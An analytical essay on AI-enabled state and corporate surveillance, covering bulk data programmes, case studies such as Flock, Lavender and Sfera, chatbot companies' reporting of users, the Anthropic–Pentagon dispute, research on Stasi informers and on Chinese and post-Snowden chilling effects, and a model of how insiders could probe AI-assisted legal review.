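The law behind this collection lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the collection continues because a special court approved a year of surveillance in March, and that approval lasts until about 17 March 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported in November that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were pushing for renewal before the newly elected Congress took office. By early December, Congress had not decided whether to renew the law or whether to require a warrant.

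Searches can also begin without suspicion of a crime. The Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* describes a restricted report by Congress's audit office, which a journalist obtained. According to that account, the FBI had opened "assessments" of more than 1,000 news outlets, officeholders and religious organisations. An assessment needs no warrant and can include searches of commercial and government databases.

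Much less is public about Britain. In November 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study of how the country's intelligence services use AI. The group concluded that the services appear to use AI to make sense of huge quantities of public and private data, and that the software can probably map relationships, predict movements and pick out targets. These conclusions are tentative because the researchers had to work from leaked documents, vague procurement notices and officials' speeches. They were more certain that when the British government does regulate AI, it exempts the intelligence agencies from many of the rules.

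The *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) endorsed, with conditions, a "light touch" regime for bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Parliament passed a version of it in 2024. The idea is reasonable for a telephone directory, but it works less well when software can combine twenty harmless datasets into a detailed picture of one person's life, because datasets are assessed individually or by type and the intrusion comes from combining them.

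### Six systems and who answers for them

At the last stage, someone acts on the results. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez followed six AI systems from the first idea to daily use. They used public documents, audits and investigative journalism to compare the systems at ten stages, such as procurement, testing and oversight. At each stage they looked for features that help a government coerce people, escape accountability or repress opponents in advance.

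| System | Place and purpose | Some of what they found |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | US, number-plate cameras | Vague search logs; unclear responsibility |
| Facial recognition vans | UK, finding suspects | Wide discretion for police operators |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, welfare fraud | More false flags for non-Dutch applicants |
| Lavender | Gaza, choosing military targets | 10% error rate; checks of about 20 seconds |
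| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, policing | Medical, location and message data in one system; simple rules for detention |
| Sfera | Moscow metro, payment by face | Detention of 141 residents over protests by 2022 |

The three researchers found these features in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, though they had expected a sharp difference between the two. In Gaza, according to the investigative reports they drew on, analysts used the human check mainly to confirm that a target was male. After a series of bias audits, Amsterdam formally dismantled its system, the only government known to have done so.

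Six cases cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers chose systems with enough public documentation to study, and they postponed studying the features that might prevent abuse. The comparison is most useful for finding ways a safeguard can fail, and the American case is the least expected example.

Flock Safety, a private company, supplies number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 American cities. Its customers, who include businesses and homeowners' associations, own the data from their cameras. Access to the data is more concentrated than its ownership, because owners share it informally with the police, and federal agencies have used such arrangements to get around state laws that restrict sharing. Officers must record a reason for each search, but many enter one too vague for an auditor to judge. Flock cannot detect when a user abuses the system. Private owners receive no legal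 or ethical training, and the police databases used to check plates are often out of date.

Having many camera owners does not by itself divide the power to monitor. Suppose a driver's former partner, a police officer, looks up her movements. If she complains, the camera's owner can say it didn't make the search, Flock can say it didn't see anything wrong, and the officer's department can point to a log entry reading "investigation". Each can send her to one of the others. Scattered ownership has increased the number of people who can watch her without giving any of them the duty or the means to stop another.

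The case does not show that central control is safer. Sfera is highly centralised, and Russian law exempts the security services from its limits on biometric data. A city that dislikes Flock can decline to renew its contract, an option nobody in Moscow has with Sfera. But Flock cameras elsewhere will still photograph that city's residents when they drive out of town.

### How AI companies watch their users

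AI companies also monitor people directly, because users tell chatbots things they might not write anywhere else. Classifiers, models trained to recognise dangerous content, score conversations for signs of violence, child abuse, weapons development and other misuse. A high score can lead to a refusal, a ban or a human review.

*Helping people when they need it most*, an August 2025 post by OpenAI, described the company's rules for reviewing and reporting users' conversations. If its systems detect a user planning to harm others, a small team reads the conversation. The team can ban the account, and it may tell the police if it sees an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. At that time, OpenAI did not report users at risk of suicide, out of respect for their privacy. That October it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal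 planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people.

American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it. OpenAI says it sent 75,027 such reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier. When a threat of violence creates an emergency, the law allows a company to disclose messages but generally doesn't require it to. Anthropic's 2025 privacy rules let it keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their scores for up to seven. Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it bans and how many users appeal.

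One such decision became a public dispute after an eighteen-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some wanted to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not report it, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. Canadian ministers demanded an explanation. OpenAI then loosened its criteria for reporting accounts to the police and said it would have reported this one under the new criteria.

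The failure to report looks terrible in hindsight, but a company cannot set its reporting threshold from one case. It also needs to know how many other users wrote similar things and hurt nobody. If a looser rule led OpenAI to report just one harmless user in 100,000 each year, the police would receive 8,000 mistaken reports, and some would end with armed officers at the door. The company has the access, does the analysis and makes most of the judgements. A banned user can appeal to the company, but someone it reports may not find out until the police arrive.

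### Why there are few suppliers

Costs favour large organisations in monitoring because most of the money is spent before a system covers anyone, on buying data, building software and connecting it to other databases. Suppose a system costs $100 million to build and $1 a year for each person it covers. In its first year, it would cost $101 per person if it covered a million people and $2 per person if it covered 100 million. A small agency therefore pays far more per person if it builds its own system than if it joins a large one.

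An organisation that already holds nineteen databases usually learns more from acquiring another than a newcomer would, because it can link the new database to the others. Five databases can form 10 pairs, and twenty can form 190, though many pairs are useless. The organisation may also be able to pay more for the new database than a newcomer could.

Agencies therefore tend to buy from the same few firms. Venntel and Babel Street appear repeatedly in Resch's account of federal purchases. Four of the six systems in *From Democracies to Autocracies* came from private vendors or public-private partnerships. Privacy International quotes the former heads of the CIA and MI6 saying that their agencies "cannot do this alone". The British government has contracted with Amazon to host intelligence data, and in 2025 it gave its national security investment fund another £330 million over four years.

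A vendor in that position can raise its prices, change how its software scores people, or refuse a use it objects to, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. Refusal may protect the public, but voters did not choose the company and cannot remove its managers. Rival software could weaken the vendors' control over analysis, since an agency can run a different model on the same records. A network is harder to replace because a police department that leaves Flock can buy other cameras but may lose access to the ones in the next town.

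## How surveillance weakens resistance to abuse

A government that wants to abuse its power on a large scale needs many people to draw up lists, search records and make arrests, and any of them may refuse. Even lawful policies depend on cooperation. A new president's orders often have no real effect until civil servants change what they do, as Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) points out in discussing the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). Surveillance weakens this check by exposing people who resist, and AI can weaken it further by taking over their work.

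### Refusing, delaying and leaking

An official who objects to an order can refuse it openly, carry it out slowly or tell outsiders about it. Open refusal is risky. Andrew De Mello, the IRS counsel, lost his post two days after he refused to release millions of home addresses. Delaying and leaking are safer because superiors cannot see everything. They may not know whether a clerk with a late file is struggling or stalling, or who sent a memo to a newspaper.

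Suppose a minister wants a list of everyone in Anna's ministry who has signed a petition against the government. Anna's colleague Tom, who keeps the personnel records, replies that the records are a mess and the list will take until spring. The minister suspects Tom is lying, but only someone who knows the records as well as he does could prove it. Software that logs every file Tom opens and compares his pace with other clerks' could supply the evidence in an afternoon, and better software could compile the list without him.

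Suppose an order needs 20 people, each with a 5% chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. The order then has a 36% chance of going through (0.95^20). Surveillance might raise that chance by cutting each person's chance of refusing to 1%, and software might raise it by cutting the number of people needed to three.

| Chance that each person refuses | Order succeeds if it needs 20 people | Order succeeds if it needs 3 people |
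|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 86% |
| 1% | 82% | 97% |

These figures are only an illustration. A government can often replace someone who refuses, and refusals are not independent, since one may encourage others. Surveillance can also prevent refusals from spreading this way if it lets a minister remove the first objector before colleagues hear about the refusal.

### Watching the officials

Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, calls civil servants a neglected source of democratic resilience. She argues that they can resist abuses because politicians cannot perfectly observe what they do or want, and that AI is removing this protection. Governments now gather more information about their staff, and software can combine files that different offices used to keep separate. Leaders can therefore identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal.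 Nagawa draws on cases from both democracies and authoritarian regimes, and concludes that the laws protecting officials' independence need updating.

Merged records make it much easier to find a leaker. Suppose 400 people in a ministry could have opened a leaked memo. The file server's log shows that 60 of them did, the printer's log shows that nine printed it, and phone records show that one of the nine called the newspaper that week. If these records were kept separately, an investigator would have to request them from three offices, and each could ask for a reason or delay. A merged system lets the investigator identify the caller with a single query and nobody else's help. That person may still be innocent, because the call may have had nothing to do with the memo.

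A possible American case came to light in April 2025, when Fortune (2025) carried a report that DOGE, then under Elon Musk, was using AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment. One woman told the magazine that the government may always have been able to read its employees' email, but she thought agencies weren't doing so. The agency in question denied using AI in personnel decisions made with DOGE but, according to Allwork.Space, did not directly say whether it was using AI to monitor its staff. Firing or reassigning workers because of their feelings about the president would be illegal, and the report does not establish that this happened. But officials who believe the report have reason to be careful about what they write, which makes it harder for them to organise resistance, since that requires writing to others.

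Resistance by officials is not always good. Voters elect governments to carry out policies, and a civil servant who quietly stalls a lawful policy is overriding those voters. The gaps in monitoring that protect Tom also protect colleagues who take bribes, or a police officer who looks up his former partner's movements. A democracy therefore has good reasons to log what its officials do. Whether the logs threaten an official like Tom depends on who can read them, for what purpose, and whether those readers can also dismiss him.

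### Anthropic and the Pentagon

When software replaces the staff who might refuse an order, the company that makes the software may become the main party left that could refuse. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is the most prominent test so far of what happens to a supplier that refuses.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told it to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined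 that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

A promise to stay within the law offers limited protection because American surveillance law has large gaps. For example, it is unsettled whether agencies need a warrant to buy location data. The clause on mass surveillance could have stopped some surveillance that the law allows.

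Anthropic had to fight in two courts because the government relied on two different laws, according to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The courts have disagreed from the start. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other while it considered the case but agreed to decide quickly, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The Defense Department reaffirmed its decision in June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

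Anthropic won again in California in August. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the court found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for its speech. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to do so. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

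The government argues that a company able to influence a system is a risk to whoever depends on it, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority agreed. This is a serious argument. Unlike a rifle maker, who has no control over a rifle once the army owns it, an AI developer may be able to train a model to refuse certain requests, supply a new version that behaves differently, or end the service. If the developer has also said that it objects to some lawful operations, commanders cannot be sure that the model will work when they need it. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) took the ruling to mean that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. There is also a democratic argument for the government's position, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's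 managers.

None of this explains why the department needed to do more than stop buying Claude. Anthropic's side made that point at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), and complained that the government normally reserves the supply-risk label for companies from hostile countries. A department that fears sudden changes could insist on a fixed version of the model that only its own staff can update. And if the danger is that a supplier can alter its model, every supplier that keeps that ability poses it, including those that have never objected to anything.

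The label also covers the department's contractors, so a company that refuses can lose much more than one contract. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Anthropic is an interested party, and nobody has measured how other suppliers have reacted. But a company considering a similar clause now knows that it could lose business by insisting on one.

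Even without the label, a supplier's refusal is weak protection. A company can drop its restrictions at any time, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. An agency may need only one willing company to do work that once required the cooperation of hundreds of analysts.

### Stasi informers and trust

Some of the best evidence on how surveillance affects political life comes from East Germany. Near the end of the regime, its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and 190,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants (Page 2026, *AI and democracy*). The informers were ordinary people who secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

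*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares East German counties on either side of district borders. Simply comparing places with many and few informers would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more of them where people were already hostile. The central government made the political decisions for the whole country, but each Stasi district office ran surveillance in its own way, so the number of informers could jump at a border where little else changed. To further reduce the influence of local conditions, the paper predicts each county's informer density from the average in the rest of its district.

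Lichter and colleagues then looked at how people in those counties answered a large German household survey after reunification in 1990. They measured differences in standard deviations, which show how much places or people typically differ from the average. An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers (over a third of the average density) lowered people's trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations. It also lowered monthly income by €84 and raised the share of time that people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People in heavily watched counties were less interested in politics and less inclined to vote. The effects were larger where a district border had divided counties that once belonged to the same province, which makes old cultural differences a less likely explanation. The journal version of the study, published in 2021, also found persistently lower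 trust.

The effect on trust is small for any one person. But the economists measured it in a democracy, after the Stasi had gone, so abolishing a surveillance system does not immediately undo its effects. The study cannot show what cameras or software would do, because someone whose brother informed on him has a reason to distrust people that someone monitored through his phone does not. It also compares higher and lower numbers of informers within a dictatorship, so it provides little evidence of what a limited system does in a country with free courts and newspapers.

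### Protests and arrests in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news in China between 2014 and 2020 with local police purchases of facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative level between province and county) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

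Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so comparing protests in places with more and less of it would not show whether it works. The economists used the weather instead. Certain conditions, such as thunder, help to predict whether unrest breaks out in a particular place on a day when there is also unrest elsewhere in China. The same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. One standard deviation more of the technology cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and by at least half where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't come from richer or better-run places buying more technology of every kind.

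The study also found that a year after buying facial recognition, police forces were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks. A government with such a force needs the cooperation of fewer officers who must face a crowd and decide whether to obey.

In the theory Xu (2020) presents in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, a dictator who cannot tell determined opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied has to keep the whole population content, for instance with welfare payments. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

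Xu tested this on about 2,860 counties, using the staggered introduction of the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system. Its first phase linked population databases with internet monitoring and with identity checks at places like hotels and railway stations. Around 40 prefectures finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how security spending changed in the two groups. This method, difference-in-differences, works only if spending would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups. Security spending rose by 4% to 12% more in the early group, depending on the statistical model. Spending on welfare and agriculture also rose in the early group, but by less than in the later group.

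The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Recorded political arrests there rose by about 0.1 per county per year more than in other counties. The average was only 0.13, so Xu describes the change as almost a doubling. That is about 63 extra arrests a year across all the pilot counties. The real number could be much higher, because human rights groups compiled the records and cannot know of every case. By 2017 the pilot counties and the others had similar numbers again. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but he could not test either explanation.

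Together, the two studies are good evidence that surveillance helped Chinese authorities suppress opposition. They do not show that it keeps the government in power, and Beraja and colleagues explicitly do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Much of the surveillance Xu studied used databases and cameras that predate modern AI. Modern AI could make such systems more effective or just cheaper.

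It is unclear how much of this would apply in a democracy. A government that needs votes cannot safely neglect people just because it no longer fears them, and courts may release those it arrests. But elections do not always prevent a government from using data to punish its opponents. Xu describes a case from Venezuela, which still held elections at the time. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and it gave officials easy-to-use software for searching the list. Researchers later found that these voters' earnings fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

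### What people stopped reading after Snowden

Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 created a natural experiment in countries with much stronger protections. Millions of people suddenly learned that the National Security Agency (NSA) might be watching what they did online, although its programmes had existed for years.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted visits to 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, which he chose by matching a Department of Homeland Security list of terrorism-related keywords. The articles, which were legal to read, received 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards. A statistical model that accounted for the existing trend estimated an immediate drop of nearly a million views a month, about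 a third of the total for May 2013.

The timing fits Penney's explanation, but the disclosures affected everybody at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Other news also drives interest in terrorism, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised that spring's figures and made the later drop look larger. Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly on the unlikely side. Perhaps a minority of cautious readers accounts for most of the fall.

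This is the most direct evidence here about people in democracies, but it concerns a mild form of behaviour. Someone who avoids an article on dirty bombs may still vote, protest and criticise the government. However, those readers had little reason to expect punishment, whereas a civil servant who knows her employer can read her messages and dismiss her has much more reason to keep quiet.

Such losses are hard to challenge in court, because a person silenced this way has to prove harm from things she did not read or say. Penney recounts that in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the US Supreme Court rejected a complaint about army surveillance of civilians because a person's fear that the army might misuse its information was not a specific enough harm. In 2013 the court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance on similar grounds.

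### Where AI fails autocrats

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that surveillance can chill speech and help regimes find their opponents, at least in the short run. They doubt the stronger claim that AI will let rulers predict and prevent opposition. Wherever a ruler sets the threshold for suspicion, there is a trade-off between false alarms and missed threats, as in Bostrom's worldwide search for plotters, and too many false alarms can provoke a backlash. They argue that more data and better engineering will not remove this trade-off, because threats are rare and people learn to avoid detection, for example by covering their faces, writing in code or no longer posting where everyone can read it.

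Local officials also distort the system. Beijing judges them by how well they keep order, so they have strong incentives to prevent visible protests and to manipulate the measures of their performance. When their methods cause too much anger, the central government loosens the rules, then tightens them again at the next sensitive moment. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's covid policy. Local officials rigidly enforced lockdowns for almost three years, protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation.

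The example shows that even a government with extensive surveillance can misjudge how much its people will tolerate. It is weaker evidence about AI, because lockdowns restricted whole cities whether or not software had rated anyone as risky, and the economy was also under strain. *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, by Chen and Zhan, gives some independent support to the idea that people adapt. It argues that surveillance in China makes people more obedient in everyday matters, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of disobeying. Even so, a ruler may not need accurate predictions. Although the Chinese protests took place, the extra arrests in Xu's data continued for at least four years.

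The trade-off is also much easier for a leader who wants to control officials rather than a whole population. Suppose a ministry has 10,000 staff, of whom 200 would leak or obstruct an abusive order. Software that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 160 potential resisters and 98 loyal employees. More than three in five flags would be correct, compared with about one in a thousand in the worldwide search for plotters at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A leader who cared only about loyalty might dismiss all 258. The backlash would probably be smaller than after a mass arrest, and the remaining staff would learn from the 98 mistaken dismissals not to look disloyal.

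### Citizens who use AI to watch politicians

AI can also help people to watch those in power. Page describes an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to look into political questions learned more and became better at telling true information from false. Their gains were similar to those from an ordinary internet search. This is reassuring about accuracy, but suggests that AI gave these people little that a search engine could not. AI's advantage may be that it saves time. In seconds, an assistant can compare a minister's speech with everything she said in the past ten years, which few voters would do themselves.

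In Brazil, activists started a project in 2016 to check the expenses of members of parliament. Their software, Rosie, flags suspicious claims and publishes them so that anyone can examine them. This is an inexpensive form of what McCubbins and Schwartz call "police patrol" oversight, carried out by citizens. It needs no help from officials inside parliament, so a government cannot stop it by finding and dismissing a leaker.

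Page contrasts this with what he calls a universal Stasi, in which a state assigns an AI agent to every citizen. The two uses need similar technology but very different access. Rosie works because Brazil's parliament publishes its members' expenses, and a government can read its employees' messages because it owns the mail server. Citizens have no comparable access to a security agency's search logs or a minister's private messages. Page adds the condition that the AI must serve the person using it. If a few companies supply everyone's assistants, one of them, or a government with influence over it, could shape what voters learn about their leaders.

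With good software, citizens can therefore catch a politician who cheats on his meal expenses more easily than they can catch an agency that spies on his opponents. To uncover that kind of spying, they still depend mostly on people like Tom. Somebody with authority also has to act on what they find, because Rosie can flag a suspicious meal but cannot make the politician repay the money.

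## What happens when a hostile government inherits the system

Officials like Tom can obstruct a government that misuses its records, but the records may outlast both him and that government. Earlier US administrations used SAVE, the system for confirming immigration status, before a later one connected it to Social Security records in 2025. Bostrom's surveillance network, kept on standby for an emergency, would carry the same risk, because a change of government puts new people in control of existing systems.

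Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models this risk mathematically. He focuses mainly on the procedures that governments use to check AI-assisted decisions against the law. These procedures are supposed to protect people from official mistakes and abuses, but Peterson argues that a hostile successor can also learn from them which abuses will get through.

### Peterson's model

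The model has three stages. First, a country sets its safeguards, such as limits on who can use a system and courts that can reverse its decisions. These change slowly. Next, under pressure to save time and money, institutions decide how much official work to route through AI and how far to standardise the checks on it. Finally, a new executive takes over, which is autocratic with probability δ (delta) and democratic otherwise. Peterson doesn't estimate δ, which would differ between countries and over time.

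Some actions are clearly legal and some are clearly illegal, but others are contested. An AI system can give only a probability that a contested action is lawful, and an official would struggle to defend a bare probability in court. The agency therefore adds thresholds and written rules that turn the probability into a pass or a flag. Actions that pass can go ahead, while flagged actions are delayed, revised or blocked. Peterson calls the boundary between a pass and a flag the "alignment surface", though "alignment" here does not mean giving AI the right goals.

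An autocrat can abuse this system openly, by doing something clearly forbidden and hoping nobody stops him. He can also abuse it covertly, by looking for contested actions that pass review and gradually weaken the limits on his power. Suppose Anna's ministry uses AI to check its rules for road grants, and a new minister wants to deny grants to the towns that voted against him. His first draft names the towns, and the system flags it. It also flags his next two, which use population density and past spending instead. The fourth version passes, although it excludes nearly all the same towns.

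The software lets the minister submit as many drafts as he likes, and few people need to know about the ones that failed. Without it, he would need many officials like Tom to interpret the rules his way and give consistent reasons for doing so.

Peterson counts either kind of abuse as a democratic failure if it destroys the constraints that let others challenge and reverse what the executive does. Elections may continue after such a failure.

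### The threshold

The covert route becomes dangerous because many small chances add up. Suppose each draft has a one in 1,000 chance of both passing review and doing lasting damage, and the minister can try 50 drafts at each point where the system makes decisions. His chance of at least one success is 22% if there are five such points and 86% if there are 40.

Peterson's threshold condition is a general version of this calculation. The chance of covert success stays at or below a chosen limit as long as:

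μ₀(r) + N(x)ν(s; r) ≤ −ln(1 − p̄)

- p̄ is the highest chance of covert success that the country is willing to accept, and ln is the natural logarithm. A limit of 25% makes the right-hand side 0.29.
- r stands for the safeguards: limits on how many drafts politicians can submit, separation between testing a policy and carrying it out, and the means to reverse abuses quickly.
- μ₀(r) is the covert risk that would exist even without the standardised system.
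- x is scale, the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review.
- N(x) is the number of decision points at that scale.
- s is codification, on a scale from 0 to 1. It measures how standardised, repeatable and well recorded the review is.
- ν(s; r) is the risk that each decision point adds. If π is the chance of at least one success at that point, ν equals −ln(1 − π).

For most of his results, Peterson simplifies N(x)ν(s; r) to η(r)xs, where x is scale, s is codification, r represents the safeguards, and η (eta) measures how easily insiders can exploit the system under those safeguards. The chance of covert success then exceeds p̄ when x is greater than (−ln(1 − p̄) − μ₀) / (ηs). This critical scale falls with more codification and rises with stronger safeguards.

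Scale and codification tend to rise together because staff are scarce. Suppose an agency's staff can examine 10% of its cases by hand. They can check half of the cases AI handles if it handles 20% of the total, but only one in eight if it handles 80%. The agency must let the software settle more of the borderline cases, which makes the boundary sharper and easier to learn. A temporary push to cut costs can therefore take a country over the threshold even if nobody weakens a safeguard.

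### Why better rules can raise the risk

Before an agency codifies its procedures, open abuse is easy because officials leave few records and nobody can say exactly which rule they broke. The first standards and logs expose the most blatant violations, so the total risk falls quickly. Later improvements have less open abuse to deter, and they also make the verdicts more consistent, so what insiders learn from one draft helps them with the next, perhaps in another department. Eventually this help to insiders outweighs the remaining deterrence, and further codification raises the total risk.

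The chance of failure under an autocrat, F, combines the two routes:

F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ)

F₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds, e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.72), and μ equals μ₀ + ηxs. In his appendix, Peterson sets F₀ = F̄e^(−bs), so F₀ falls as codification increases. F̄ is the chance that open abuse succeeds without any codification, and b measures how strongly codification deters open abuse.

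The example below uses these equations with the illustrative values F̄ = 0.5, b = 4, x = 0.5, η = 2 and μ₀ = 0.05. Half of all official decisions therefore go through the system.

| Codification (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Covert abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 22% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 36% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 48% | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 65% | 65% |

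The total risk is lowest when s is about 0.23. Full codification almost eliminates open abuse but leaves the country in more danger than no codification at all. These figures assume that an autocrat takes power. If δ is 20%, the overall chance of failure falls from 10% to 8% and then climbs to 13% as codification increases.

With s at 0.6 and a 25% limit on covert success, the critical scale is about 20% of decisions, well below the 50% in the example. Safeguards that halved η would double the critical scale to 40% and cut the total risk at that level of codification from 50% to 33%.

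### Why a later government may not undo it

A democratic government that inherits the system after a crisis and wants to make it safer can rarely rebuild it from scratch, because benefit payments and permits already depend on the software. It will also want to keep the records that expose abuse. But it can reduce the standardisation that helps insiders, for example by separating departments that share the same review rules.

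Peterson shows that such a government may reasonably stop the repair too early if the next step doesn't seem worth it. Larger systems are harder to take apart. In the example, a government that inherited a standardisation level of 0.6 would have to reduce it to 0.24 to bring the chance of covert success down to 25%. If it stopped at 0.4, the chance would still be 36%.

His formula for covert success implies that the political value of repair rises as the work proceeds, although he writes that it falls. In the example, cutting standardisation from 1 to 0.8 lowers the chance of covert success by about 8 percentage points, while cutting it from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers it by 14. Governments will therefore stop halfway only if the cost of repair, including the loss of useful standardisation, rises fast enough to outweigh this growing benefit. That is plausible for software that hundreds of offices share,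 but it is an assumption that would need checking.

Peterson also assumes that the government takes the danger seriously. A government that expects to stay in office, or to use the system against its opponents, has less reason to fix anything.

### Which assumptions matter

The result about codification depends heavily on the contested area staying large. Clearer rules might settle contested questions and leave an autocrat fewer to exploit. Suppose 80% of contested cases remain exploitable when s is 0.5, but only 30% when s is 1. Covert risk depends on the product of s and that share. The product falls from 0.40 to 0.30, so completing the codification makes the country safer. Peterson accepts this in an appendix, but he expects the contested area to shrink slowly because people disagree about values as well as wording. That argument is more convincing for emergency powers than for tax deadlines.

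Insiders must also find the system's loopholes before their overseers do. Ministers can submit drafts repeatedly, while a court sees only the cases brought to it. But if auditors could run the same tests on the same software, they might find the loopholes first and close them. The model does not include an overseer who searches this way.

The simple formula treats each decision point as a separate opportunity. Peterson warns that shared software could make matters worse, because a trick that works in one agency may work in others. But if 40 offices use identical software, a trick that fails in one will also fail in the other 39. Shared software can therefore lower the chance that an autocrat finds any loophole, but greatly increase the damage if he does.

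The value of δ is also fixed regardless of how well the government performs. Yet Peterson himself says that strained public services help anti-establishment challengers, some of whom could be autocrats. If moving from s = 0.2 to s = 0.6 improved services enough to cut δ from 20% to 15%, the overall chance of failure would fall from 7.9% to 7.5%, despite the greater risk under an autocrat.

Other assumptions matter less. If an autocrat had to choose between open and covert abuse, the total risk would be the larger of the two risks. In the example, it would still be lowest when s is close to 0.2.

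### What evidence would count against it

Peterson illustrates his argument with a hypothetical regulator that an executive turns against political opponents. He has no data on real changes of government, but he makes testable predictions. After a change of government, he expects actions that follow correct procedure but provoke public dispute to be more common where AI review covers more decisions and its criteria are more stable. The effect should be strongest where insiders can test drafts quickly, and weaker where AI only gives advice. He also expects governments to keep the records after a crisis but only partly reduce standardisation.

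The model would be less plausible if agencies that use AI only for advice had just as many of these disputes, if limiting access to the system's feedback made no difference, or if a series of governments fully dismantled their emergency systems.

The main difficulty is that good records also make official decisions easier to dispute, so an increase in disputes could mean that oversight is working. Researchers would need to look inside agencies for signs that officials are probing the system, such as resubmitting a rejected policy with new reasons until it passes.

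### Why he still wants audits

Codification combines auditability and standardisation, which a designer can partly separate. Auditability means that overseers can see and challenge what officials did. Standardisation here means that insiders can predict what will pass. In Peterson's model, more auditability always lowers the risk and more standardisation always raises it. Codification eventually raises the total risk only because most reforms increase both together.

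In the example, raising auditability to 1 while holding standardisation at 0.2 would reduce the total risk to 23%, compared with 39% at best when both are set to the same level. An agency could move towards this by keeping full logs for courts and auditors while limiting how many drafts a minister's staff can test. It could also assign the review to people who do not carry out the policy.

It should not go further and hide its reasons from everyone, because people like Anna need those reasons to appeal. Limiting repeated testing by politicians would not take away those people's right to an explanation.

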